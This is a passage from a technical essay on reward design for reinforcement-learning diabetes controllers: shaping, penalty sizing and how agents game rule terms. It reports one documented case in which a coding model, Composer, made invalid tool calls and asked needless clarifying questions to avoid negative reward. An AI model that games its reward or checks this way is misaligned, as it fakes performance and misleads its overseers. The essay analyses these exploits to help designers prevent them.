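Let M(π) be the expected discounted return that a policy π earns from the main term, and R(π) what it earns from all the rule terms. Call the best policy for glucose alone π_g, and the best policy for the sum π_s. No policy beats π_s on the sum, so

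M(π_s) + R(π_s) ≥ M(π_g) + R(π_g)

Moving the terms around gives

M(π_g) − M(π_s) ≤ R(π_s) − R(π_g)

On the left is the glucose return lost by optimising the sum instead of glucose alone. The inequality limits this loss to the extra points that π_s earns from the rules. If all the rule terms together add at least L and at most U points in any hour, the right-hand side can't be larger than

(U − L) × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ²³)

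The second bracket is the discounted number of steps in GUIDE's day. It is about 19.2 for γ = 0.98 and 21.4 for γ = 0.99, the value Khamesian and colleagues used for one of their algorithms. A rule adds 0 when its condition doesn't hold, so the range from L to U has to include 0 even if the rule's own clipping range doesn't.

When the rules are small, this calculation is reassuring, and it doesn't require training an agent. If together the rules never add more than 5 points or subtract more than 20 in an hour, they can lower the day's total by at most 480 points. That is less than the reward lost by spending a single hour at 150 instead of 125.

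With one penalty of up to 1,000 points, the limit is about 19,200, which is too loose to help because a perfect day at 125 earns about 23,050. The inequality would still hold if the agent left the patient at a steady 171 all day, or at 50 for the first seven hours. The decision condition suggests that such behaviour is unlikely, but the bound can't rule it out, because it assumes that π_g triggers the full penalty every hour and π_s never does.

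A designer who can train an agent on glucose alone can get a tighter bound from the previous step of the derivation. If every rule is a penalty, R(π_s) can't be above zero, so the loss in glucose return is at most the total of the penalties that π_g would incur. For example, if the glucose-only agent repeats an action three times a day and each repeat is penalized 1,000 points, the rules can lower the glucose return by at most 3,000 points, compared with 19,200 under the earlier bound. The bound is looser if some rules give bonuses, since π_s might collect many more of them than π_g.

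Both versions describe the best possible policies, which training may not find. They also limit the total loss without showing how it is spread over the day. A loss of 950 points could come from slightly higher glucose all afternoon or from one hour at 60 instead of 75.

### Why dividing by 1,000 can matter

Dividing GUIDE's whole reward by 1,000 changes neither the best policy nor the balance between glucose and the rules. But several training algorithms that Khamesian and colleagues used add their own terms, which the division does not shrink.

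One of the algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC), adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are. The bonus keeps the agent trying different actions during training. Khamesian and colleagues fix the bonus's weight at 0.2. In a choice between two actions, the best policy under SAC's objective picks the better one with odds of e^(d/0.2) to 1, where d is the difference between their scaled returns.

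For the second bolus that gains 1,135 points, d is 1.135 without a repetition charge, and the odds in favour of injecting are about 290 to 1. With the assumed charge of 1,000, d falls to 0.135 and the odds to about 2 to 1. If the reward were not divided by 1,000, d would be 135 even with the charge, and the agent would practically always inject. These odds are only illustrative, because GUIDE's real action has six components, but they show that a rule can make an agent less likely to choose the best action without changing which action is best. Fox and colleagues also used SAC, but let the algorithm tune the entropy weight during training, which should make the scale of the reward matter less.

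Two of GUIDE's other algorithms, TD3-BC and CQL-BC, learn from a fixed set of simulated experience. They add an imitation term that penalises the agent for straying from the actions in that data. If its weight is a fixed number, dividing the reward by 1,000 makes imitation 1,000 times stronger relative to glucose and the rules. Some versions of these algorithms rescale the return to cancel this effect, but GUIDE doesn't specify which version it used. CQL-BC also has a fixed-weight term that lowers the estimated return for actions outside the data.

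An agent can therefore ignore or follow a rule for reasons unrelated to the sum of rewards. With the same GUIDE reward, average time in range was 69.4 percent for SAC trained by direct interaction with the simulator and 85.5 percent for CQL-BC. The algorithms differ in many other ways, so the entropy and imitation terms may explain only part of the gap. But a designer who removes a rule and sees no change in behaviour should check whether the imitation term kept the policy from changing.

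### Very large penalties

Some designers try to prevent one outcome from being traded for gains elsewhere by giving it a very large penalty. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes an insulin controller whose reward is −15,000 whenever the next glucose value is 39 mg/dL or lower. Otherwise the reward is 10 × (100 − RI), where RI is a standard risk index that is near 0 at about 112 mg/dL and rises as glucose moves away from that value in either direction. Sarkar writes that the penalty forces the agent to dose very conservatively when a lot of insulin is active and glucose is falling.

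Sarkar's 15,000-point penalty for a severe low is less extreme than it looks, because it equals the reward for fifteen perfect five-minute steps, or 75 minutes. The reward follows *G2P2C* (Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues, 2024), which subtracts 15 points for the same event and gives 288 as the highest possible total for a day, or 1 point per step. Sarkar's version multiplies that scale by 1,000.

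The penalty affects decisions much more, though, than you would expect from the 75-minute figure. Under Sarkar's formula, a reading of 150 earns about 971 points and a reading of 200 earns 884, a difference of only 87. Making up for one severe low would take more than fourteen hours at 150 instead of 200.

A larger dose makes a severe low more likely but not certain, so the expected penalty is the full penalty multiplied by the added probability. Suppose a larger bolus would bring glucose from 200 to 150 for three hours, a gain of about 3,140 points before discounting. If the penalty were the only downside, the bolus would raise the expected reward unless it increased the chance of a severe low by more than 21 percentage points. No doctor would accept that risk, and dosing that allowed it would not be conservative.

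How much a low reduces the day's total reward depends on whether the simulation continues. If it continues, every further reading at or below 39 subtracts another 15,000 points. If it ends, the agent also loses the rewards for the rest of the day. With twelve hours left, at around 950 points a step, this loss is about 137,000 points, and the acceptable risk falls to about 2 percentage points. Most of the agent's caution would then come from the lost rewards rather than the penalty. That caution would be weaker in a training method that subtracts the average reward from each step, as Hettiarachchi and colleagues' method does, because ordinary future steps then add little to the total.

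The agent also gets little warning of the large penalty, because the reward stays well above zero until the penalty applies. A reading of 54 mg/dL, at the edge of the range that needs immediate treatment, still earns about 815 points, and a reading of 40 earns 636. At 39, the reward is −15,000. An agent has to learn about this drop from rare events, or learn that slightly low readings tend to precede it.

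Hettiarachchi and colleagues' results show how much depends on factors other than the penalty. They trained four algorithms with the same penalty and tested them on simulated patients who ate 180 grams of carbohydrate a day without announcing their meals. They counted a run as a failure if glucose left the sensor's range of 39 to 600 mg/dL.

| Controller | Failures, adults (%) | Failures, adolescents (%) |
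|---|---|---|
| G2P2C | 1.62 | 1.48 |
| PPO | 2.79 | 4.93 |
| A2C | 9.11 | 14.41 |
| SAC | 59.49 | 82.06 |
| Standard insulin regimen with carbohydrate-counting errors | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The best learned controller, G2P2C, adds short-range planning to PPO, a common algorithm. All four learned controllers failed more often than the standard regimen, which had the advantage of receiving meal information in advance. None was also trained without the penalty, so the table shows that the penalty didn't guarantee safety but not how much caution it produced. Sarkar's paper provides no separate test of this, since its time in range and failure rates for PPO are identical to those reported by Hettiarachchi and colleagues.

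How large would a penalty have to be to guarantee safety? Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive an answer for systems without randomness. They assume that once a violation has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps. A car too close to a pedestrian to brake in time is their example. In their set-up, the agent receives −C at every step for ever after a violation. Every safe action is then worth more than every unsafe one if

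C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards in a step. The formula is the decision condition in its worst case. The unsafe action earns the maximum until the violation, the safe one earns the minimum for ever, and the penalty still has to tip the balance.

On Sarkar's scale, ordinary rewards run from 1,000 down to about 0 at a glucose of 600 mg/dL. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, the value Fox and colleagues used, and a low that becomes unavoidable three hours ahead, the formula guarantees avoidance only if C exceeds 436 per step. That is equivalent to a single penalty of about 43,600, nearly three times Sarkar's. An agent trained with it would hold a patient at 600 mg/dL indefinitely, which is itself an emergency, rather than accept a severe low three hours away.

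Randomness raises the requirement further. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) study tasks that end in either a goal or an unsafe state, and look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible. In their simplest example, every move loses 1 point, the unsafe state is one move away and the goal is two. If entering the unsafe state loses the same 1 point as any other move, the best policy goes straight there because that ends the task sooner. It heads for the goal only once the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2.

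In general, their threshold is the range of ordinary rewards multiplied by D/C, where D is the longest expected time to finish the task. C, which here is not the penalty above, measures how much the choice of policy can change the chance of a safe ending. It ranges from 0 for no influence to 1 for full control in a task without randomness. By this reasoning, an insulin-only controller facing unannounced meals may need a larger penalty than an agent like GUIDE's, which can recommend a snack when glucose falls.

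Setting a penalty far above the threshold can also make training harder. In a small grid world where the agent had to avoid lava and a quarter of its moves were replaced by random ones, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties made training take longer. When Fox and colleagues adapted trained agents to new patients, removing the 100,000-point penalty for extreme glucose made returns more consistent during training, which gave the algorithm a steadier signal to learn from. They could remove it partly because those agents had already learned to avoid the extremes.

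Penalising falling glucose sooner can prevent lows but leave the patient with high glucose for more of the day. In the set-up with smaller meal doses, *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* compared two rewards that both gave −100 below 54 mg/dL. One began to penalise falling glucose at 72 mg/dL and the other at 90. With the threshold at 72, the simulated patient spent 0.5 percent of the time low and 11.4 percent high. Raising it to 90 eliminated the lows but increased the time high to 16.4 percent. Time in range fell from 88.1 to 83.6 percent, almost the same as under the standard regimen, which involved no learning. The largest penalty was the same in both rewards, so the difference came from where the penalties began.

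## When an added term leaves the best policy unchanged

A term added only to speed up learning shouldn't change which policy is best. Keeping the term small limits how much glucose return the policy can lose, but even a small term can change the policy's decisions. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged however large the added term is.

### A bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each circle, it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

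Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows the same problem with four positions in a row and a goal after the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for the move into the goal. Stepping forward and back therefore loses 2 points. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step, the round trip gains 1 point. Without discounting, the agent then earns more by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

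Subtracting the 3 points when the agent steps back fixes this. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus was added, and the agent still gets an immediate bonus for each step forward.

### The general form and its proof

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the general version of this solution in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to a next state s′, it receives the extra reward

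F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1.

The proof adds up the extra rewards. Over a day of 24 steps, like GUIDE's, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ²³[γΦ(s₂₄) − Φ(s₂₃)]

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every potential except the first and the last, which leaves

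γ²⁴Φ(s₂₄) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because the day has already started in that state. It can influence Φ(s₂₄), so the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so a policy that was 50 points short of the best is still 50 points short, and the best policy stays the same.

The final potential is easy to overlook because discounting shrinks it to nothing in a task that never ends. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, point out that it remains in finite episodes and that the designer has to remove it. The designer also has to remove it when an episode ends early, for instance because glucose has become unsurvivable.

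The proof holds for any potential, but some help the agent more than others. The ideal potential of a state is the highest return the agent can still earn from there. With it, a mistake loses points immediately, and the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows these values before training, so designers use estimates. Ng and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a move went in the intended direction about 80 percent of the time. They estimated the number of moves left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

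For GUIDE, the potential could be a rough forecast of the glucose score still to be earned, based on current glucose and the insulin still active. If the agent injected a second dose too soon, the forecast would drop and the agent would lose points in that hour, long before glucose fell too low.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. The agent makes the same updates either way. So the potential acts as a first guess, which the agent can correct through experience.

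### A meal-spacing rule in both forms

GUIDE's penalty for eating soon after a meal differs from shaping, as a simplified patient with three states can illustrate. The patient's last meal was one hour ago, two hours ago, or at least three hours ago. An ordinary rule subtracts 200 points for a snack less than three hours after the last meal. A shaping version gives the three states potentials of −200, −100 and 0, in that order.

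The table compares two agents that start with no recent meal. One snacks in the first hour and then waits. The other snacks in the first and second hours and then waits. The discount factor is 0.98.

| Hour | Shaping, one snack | Shaping, two snacks | Penalty, one snack | Penalty, two snacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −196 | −196 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +102 | +4 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | +102 | 0 | 0 |
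| 4 | 0 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total | 0 | 0 | 0 | −196 |

Shaping still discourages the second snack when the agent chooses it, because the agent receives 4 points that hour instead of 102. But the agent gets the difference back over the next two hours, whereas it never recovers the points it loses to the ordinary penalty.

No potential would reproduce the penalty, so the penalty does not have the invariant form. Both agents start with no recent meal and are in that state again four hours later, so any potential gives them the same total, but the penalty gives them different totals.

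Suppose the second snack would add 150 points to the glucose score in the hour the agent eats it and have no later effect. Eating it is still the best choice under shaping, but the agent does better to skip it under the penalty. If the snack added 250 points, the agent should eat it under either rule.

The three-state patient also shows why the potential should be zero at the end of the day. If the designer forgets to set it to zero, the agent loses 196 points for a snack in the last hour and has no time to earn them back, so it might leave a late glucose low untreated. Setting the final potential to zero removes this loss.

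### The repetition rule

A repetition penalty needs only two states, one for having acted in the last hour and one for having done nothing. Suppose again that a repeated action loses 1,000 points, and that only actions in consecutive hours count as repeats. Over four hours, one agent injects in the first and second hours only, and another injects in the first and third only. Both give two injections, and both start and finish in the "did nothing" state. A term based on a potential would therefore add the same total to both agents' rewards, but the penalty subtracts 1,000 points only from the agent that injected twice in a row.

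Forcing the penalty into the invariant form produces absurd numbers. If the agent acts two hours in a row, its state is "acted" both before and after the second action, so the extra reward for that action is 0.98Φ − Φ, or −0.02Φ, where Φ is the potential of "acted". For this to equal −1,000, Φ must be 50,000. If the potential of "did nothing" is 0, the agent would then earn 49,000 points for its first injection and lose 50,000 in the next hour without one.

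GUIDE's real state includes a six-hour record of meals and doses, so two schedules with different timing may not lead back to the same state, but the daily total can still be used as a test. Under potential-based shaping, every policy that starts the day in the same state gets the same total from the added term. Khamesian and colleagues' repetition term discourages repeated actions, so a policy that often repeats should get a lower total from it than one that never does. A designer can check any of the rules by running two different policies from the same starting states and comparing the average discounted total from that rule alone. If the totals differ by more than chance would explain, the rule is not potential-based shaping.

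A rule can fail this test and still leave the best policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple counterexample, an added term equal to the main reward. Better policies collect more of this term, but it doubles every policy's return, so the ranking stays the same. The potential-based form is necessary only if the guarantee has to hold however the environment behaves, as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* also state. For a particular rule in a particular simulator, the designer has to check whether the penalty exceeds the glucose benefit of any action it discourages.

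### Potentials for actions

Sometimes a designer wants to recommend an action rather than rate a state. In 2003, Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a is the current action and a′ is the next one. The potentials cancel as before, but the sum now leaves −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it compares actions.

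Suppose injecting is really worth 100 points and doing nothing is worth 90. To encourage injecting, the designer gives it a potential of 50 and gives doing nothing a potential of 0. After training, the agent values injecting at 50 and doing nothing at 90. If it picks the higher value, it does nothing, the opposite of what the designer intended. If it adds the potentials back first, it compares 100 with 90 and injects.

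In GUIDE, training would also have to include this correction. In TD3-BC, for example, one network proposes actions and another estimates their value, and training pushes the first network towards actions with high estimated values. The designer would have to add the potential to these estimates when training the first network. Otherwise, it would learn the wrong preference among actions.

Potentials that depend only on the state need no such correction, because they lower the value of every action in a state equally. This also keeps the relative odds of the actions the same for an agent that chooses partly at random. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) shows that potential-based shaping preserves the best stochastic policies and also works with soft Q-learning, which, like SAC, rewards randomness.

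Potentials that depend on the action as well as the state can't reproduce GUIDE's penalties either. The size of a GUIDE penalty depends on the current state and action, while Wiewiora and colleagues' term also depends on the agent's next action. The two can match only if the potential is the same for every next action, in which case it depends only on the state.

### Attempts to convert any reward

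A doctor can more easily say "don't snack twice in a row" than assign a number to every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a method for automatically converting any such advice into a potential in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a potential from the expert's rewards, and the changing potential supplies the shaping term. They argued that if the potential starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back to its learned values and can choose the action with the highest one.

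Behboudian and colleagues found an error in this argument. The current potential is left over after the potentials cancel, not the initial one. Starting the potential at zero therefore removes the bias only for the first action the agent ever takes. After that, the potential has changed and the learned values are biased by the new amount.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the error in the 2015 method on a two-by-two grid. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, and a deliberately bad expert gave it 1 point for each advised move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent using the 2015 method did not settle on the best route, even when it explored more. When they added the current potential back, the agent found the route. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice at all. The potential kept falling during training, so the agent added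 back a more negative number than the one that had shaped its earlier rewards, which discouraged the moves the expert recommended.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns separate values for the task and the advice, combines them when choosing actions, and reduces the weight of the advice to zero before training ends. PIES found the best route despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice, on the small grid and in two larger tasks. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the speed of the reduction to suit the advice, and had to reduce the weight much faster when the advice was bad. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this as a weakness, since a fixed schedule can keep bad advice for too long or drop good advice too soon.

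Another approach lets the agent collect bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all at the end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such methods preserve the best policy only if the added reward at each step doesn't depend on later actions. GUIDE's rules appear to meet this condition, but the final subtraction has to make up for discounting, so it grows with the length of the episode. In GUIDE's 24-step day, a penalty from the first hour would be multiplied by at most 1.6 when it is added back at the end. For an insulin pump with 288 steps a day and γ = 0.99, the factor would be about 18.

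Forbes and colleagues tried this approach on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and the final correction reached about 10¹⁹. The agent learned to stand still. A version that cancelled each bonus one step later avoided such huge corrections but scored lower than training with the uncorrected bonus. PIES did well until the bonus had nearly faded out, then got worse and never recovered.

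Their own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter a decision. The agent estimates the value of the main reward and the bonus separately. If an action is worse than the current policy on the main reward but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS reduces the bonus until the action looks slightly worse. If an action is at least as good on the main reward but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve.

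All the ADOPS versions scored higher on average than the uncorrected bonus, and Forbes and colleagues report that the gain was statistically significant for one version, which phases in the correction as the value estimates improve. The experiment used a game with a bonus for exploring, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with medical penalties.

If ADOPS were applied to GUIDE's repetition penalty, the goal would still be a policy that is best for glucose alone. ADOPS preserves every such policy, so the penalty wouldn't even break a tie in favour of fewer injections. That is useful if the penalty is there to help the agent learn, but it defeats the purpose if the penalty is there because patients dislike repeated injections.

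### Learning aid or preference

A designer choosing the form of a rule can ask whether the main term already penalises the harm the rule is meant to prevent. GUIDE's glucose term already penalises the low glucose that follows two insulin doses too close together, so a separate penalty for the second dose counts that harm twice and may lead the agent to skip doses that would have helped. If the rule only serves to give earlier feedback, it should be potential-based.

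The size of the added term also matters less in this form. Doubling the potentials can make learning faster or slower, but it can't change the best policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based terms with ordinary ones for training a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly, but they were much less sensitive to scaling and therefore easier to tune.

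Potential-based shaping preserves the policy that is best in the simulator, which may not be best for the patient. If GUIDE's glucose predictor underestimates how far glucose falls after a badly timed dose, the best policy in the simulator may include such doses, and shaping will not remove them. An ordinary penalty could compensate for the error, but its size would have to reflect how much harm the simulator leaves out.

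Other harms, such as the discomfort of an extra injection, never appear in the glucose readings. A rule about such harms expresses a preference and should change the best policy, so it needs an ordinary penalty. The designer has to justify the penalty's weight by what patients would accept, because theorems about shaping don't determine it.

If the meal-spacing rule is meant to limit the rise in glucose from food, it should be potential-based, because the glucose term already covers that harm. If it is meant to spare the patient interruptions, it should remain a penalty.

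## How an agent can game the rule terms

A rule responds only to what its formula measures, so an agent can sometimes collect a bonus or avoid a penalty without helping the patient. In the headings below, "derived" means the exploit follows from a formula, and "documented" means someone has seen a trained system use it.

Khamesian and colleagues report no gaming by GUIDE's agents. Every trained agent kept glucose below 70 mg/dL for less than 1 percent of the time on average, which is evidence against any trick that needs frequent lows. But those averages come from the same learned predictor that the agents trained on, and the paper plots the typical number and size of actions for only one patient. The GUIDE examples here are all derived rather than reported, and they assume bonus and penalty sizes that the paper doesn't give.

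### Creating the condition for a bonus (derived)

A bonus for treating a problem can reward an agent for causing the problem. Suppose GUIDE's meal rules add 200 points, the largest meal coefficient, for a snack when glucose is below 70. An agent could inject insulin at a normal glucose level, wait for glucose to fall below 70 and then collect the bonus for a snack.

This would fail, because an hour at 65 mg/dL scores −420 and an hour at 125 scores +1,200, so the agent would lose 1,620 points to gain 200. A shorter low would also lose more than it gains. If glucose falls evenly from 125 to 65 over an hour, so that only the last reading is low, the hour still scores 735 points less than an hour at a steady 125, and the climb back loses another 600.

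But the same bonus can reward late treatment. Suppose glucose is 71. A snack now would hold it at 75 for the next hour, while waiting would let it settle at 69. Waiting loses 193 points of glucose score, but a snack an hour later then earns the bonus, which is worth 196 points after discounting. The agent therefore gains 3 points by letting the patient go low first.

With larger bonuses, an agent can gain reward by causing the problem the rule is meant to correct. GUIDE's insulin coefficients go up to 2,000. If a rule gave 2,000 points for injecting insulin when glucose is above 180, an agent could recommend a snack that raises glucose from 150 to 185 and inject an hour later. Spending two hours at 185 instead of 150 would lose about 1,530 points, but the discounted bonus would be 1,960, for a net gain of about 430.

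Kwon and colleagues' reward has a related weakness that doesn't depend on a guessed bonus. It can favor giving a meal bolus late. Their main term compares two-hour forecasts with and without the agent's action, and the forecasts as described include food already eaten but not the next scheduled meal. Suppose glucose is 120, a meal is due in 20 minutes, and the agent gives the right bolus for it. Because the forecast omits the meal, it might show glucose at 60 for the whole second hour, which would lose 18 points. If the agent instead waits until the meal has raised glucose to 240, a bolus that brings it into range for the second hour earns 14.4 points. Waiting an hour at an average of 210 loses only 1.8 points under the inaction penalty.

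The agent's observations include a flag for the period 15 to 30 minutes before a meal, so the designers evidently wanted early doses. The agents must also keep a separate cost for glucose risk below a limit, which discourages waiting. Including scheduled meals in both forecasts would fix the reward itself.

For an ordinary bonus for recovering from low glucose, the designer can subtract points when glucose enters the low range and return them when it leaves. Potential-based shaping uses the same method to stop the bicycle from earning reward by riding in circles. Often the designer can drop the bonus, since the glucose term already rewards recovery.

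### Waiting just past a time threshold (derived)

Suppose a rule subtracts a flat 300 points for any bolus given less than 180 minutes after the previous one. The last bolus was at 7:10, and at 10:00 the agent decides to inject. GUIDE's agent can choose any five-minute slot in the coming hour, so it can pick 10:10 and avoid the penalty. If the bolus lowers glucose from 200 to 150, waiting ten minutes loses the improvement at two readings, or 189 points, so the agent gains 111 points overall.

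If a rule penalizes insulin doses given less than three hours apart, an agent can avoid the penalty by delaying a dose from 170 minutes after the previous one to 180. The delay barely helps the patient, because the earlier dose is nearly as active at 180 minutes as at 170, so the new dose can still cause insulin stacking.

A graded penalty gives the agent less reason to delay a useful dose. If the rule subtracts 2 points for each minute under 180 since the last dose, injecting 10 minutes early loses only 20 points. But the penalty still falls to zero at 180 minutes, however large the last dose was. Penalising the amount of insulin still active would address the danger more directly.

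GUIDE's timing choice causes a different problem if the repetition rule counts decisions instead of minutes. Suppose it penalises actions chosen in consecutive hours:

| First decision and injection | Second decision and injection | Gap | Penalised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00, injects at 8:00 | 9:00, injects at 9:55 | 115 minutes | Yes |
| 8:00, injects at 8:55 | 10:00, injects at 10:00 | 65 minutes | No |

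The rule would penalise the pair of injections that are further apart and allow the pair that are closer together. To avoid this, the designer has to measure the time between the injections themselves.

### Replacing two moderate doses with one large dose (derived)

GUIDE's repetition term discourages repeated actions, but Khamesian and colleagues don't describe any rule that penalises the size of a dose. If the repetition penalty were 1,000 points, an agent would lose that much for injecting 5 units in each of two consecutive hours, but nothing for injecting 10 units at once.

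Two smaller doses are often safer than one large dose because the agent can see how glucose responds to the first and reduce or skip the second. Suppose the large dose leads to an hour with glucose at 60, when the smaller doses would have kept it at 75. The agent loses 949 points for that hour but still comes out 51 points ahead. If the low arrives three hours later, discounting shrinks the loss to 893 points and the agent's advantage grows.

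Kwon and colleagues' friction term subtracts 0.005 points per unit as well as 0.005 per bolus, so it gives the agent little reason to combine doses. Two 5-unit doses reduce the reward by 0.060 points and one 10-unit dose reduces it by 0.055, a small difference that still favours the large dose.

A penalty on the highest level of active insulin would favour the smaller doses instead. On a pump that counts a dose down evenly over four hours, a 5-unit bolus has 3.75 units left after an hour. A second 5-unit bolus then brings the total to 8.75 units, compared with 10 for a single 10-unit dose. The designer could penalise each active unit above a safe limit, which would discourage both large doses and closely spaced ones.

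### Going further once a clipped penalty has reached its floor (derived)

Khamesian and colleagues clip their rule terms partly to prevent exploitation. An upper bound helps because it stops an agent from collecting an ever-larger bonus. But a lower bound can make exploitation easier, because worse behaviour loses no more points once the penalty has reached that bound.

Suppose a rule subtracts 50 points for each unit of insulin above 4, down to a floor of −200. An 8-unit dose loses 200 points, and so does a 15-unit dose, the largest that GUIDE allows. If raising the dose from 8 units to 12 would add 150 points to the simulated glucose score, the agent takes the larger dose, because the penalty stays the same. Without the floor, the extra four units would lose another 200 points, which would outweigh the gain.

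The designer can prevent this exploit by setting the floor at or below the worst penalty that an allowed action can trigger, which for this rule is −550, the penalty for 15 units. The floor would still protect training from a faulty reading or a programming error, but the agent could no longer increase the dose without adding to the penalty.

Clipping an input can have the same effect as clipping the penalty. Kwon and colleagues' glucose forecasts can't go below 40 mg/dL, and steady glucose at that level has a risk score of 9.4 per step. A bolus that would push the forecast to 20 therefore scores no worse than one that would push it to 40. Their simulator blocks boluses when glucose is below 70, but that doesn't prevent an oversized bolus when glucose is 120.

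A floor under the whole reward can also make individual penalties ineffective. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for solving a calculus problem, with partial credit for correct steps. It subtracts 0.3 if the model repeats itself without reaching the right answer and 0.5 if it doesn't put its final answer in the required format. The total can't fall below 0. An answer that earns 0.4 in partial credit but breaks the format rule therefore gets 0 whether or not it also repeats itself, so the repetition penalty has no effect. The designers added that penalty because models often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit.

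### Doing nothing because every action is charged (derived for GUIDE, documented in a coding model)

Several modest penalties on the same action can add up to a strong reason never to take it. This can happen even when a skilled agent would earn more reward by taking the action, because the agent has to practise before it becomes skilled and is penalised while it practises.

Suppose each injection loses 600 points in rule penalties, while a well-chosen bolus gains 1,135 points of glucose score and a badly chosen one loses 1,000. Without the penalties, an agent that chooses well half the time would gain an average of 68 points per injection, so it would keep injecting and could improve. With the penalties, it loses an average of 532 points per injection and scores better by doing nothing. Injecting becomes worthwhile only once the agent chooses well about 75 percent of the time, but an agent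 that has stopped injecting may never learn to choose that well. The designer can phase in the penalties after the agent has learned to control glucose, or waive them when the glucose level clearly requires treatment.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, found a similar exploit in its coding model, Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor's training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

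Part of Composer's reward also depended on the edits it made to users' code. At one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. According to a summary by Daily Dose of Data Science, this made Composer edit code less often, and Cursor changed how the reward treated clarifying questions.

The closest candidate for a documented case of such gaming in diabetes is in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diabetes Care* (Rathore, 2025), a master's thesis at the National College of Ireland. Rathore trained an agent to choose among three levels of insulin. The reward combined progress towards the target range with penalties for low glucose and insulin use. On patients held out from training, the agent used 1.34 units per step, about 86 percent less than the 9.72 units used by a simple rule-based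 controller. Rathore concludes that the two penalties outweighed the range term.

The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Average glucose under the agent was 593 mg/dL, a medical emergency, and glucose was in range only 1.39 percent of the time. But the rule-based controller gave seven times as much insulin and had the same time in range. The reported counts imply 72 steps per episode, so 1.39 percent is one step per episode for each controller. The extra insulin produced one step of low glucose per episode.

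In that simulation, an agent that saved insulin may have given up very little glucose control, because neither dose could provide it. Rathore also lists the coarse choice of doses and the simplified simulation among the reasons for the poor results. To show that the insulin penalty was responsible for them, someone would have to train the same agent without the penalty, in a simulator where a better policy can keep glucose in range. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more controlled set-up, a glucose task whose proxy reward deliberately prioritizes the cost of insulin and hospital visits over health risk.

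### Staying at the edge of a flat range (derived)

The main term can also be gamed. If every reading from 70 to 180 mg/dL earns the same reward, an agent gains nothing directly by holding glucose at 125 instead of 75. It could keep glucose near the lower edge, where a small error causes a low. GUIDE's glucose term discourages this by giving an hour at 75 a score of 109 points, compared with 1,200 at 125.

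*Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) seems at first to provide an example of such gaming. It describes an insulin-dosing agent trained with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each available dose. The reward gave a bonus for glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and penalties for glucose outside that range. The abstract reports a mean glucose of 80.06 mg/dL and a reward of 10, the maximum.

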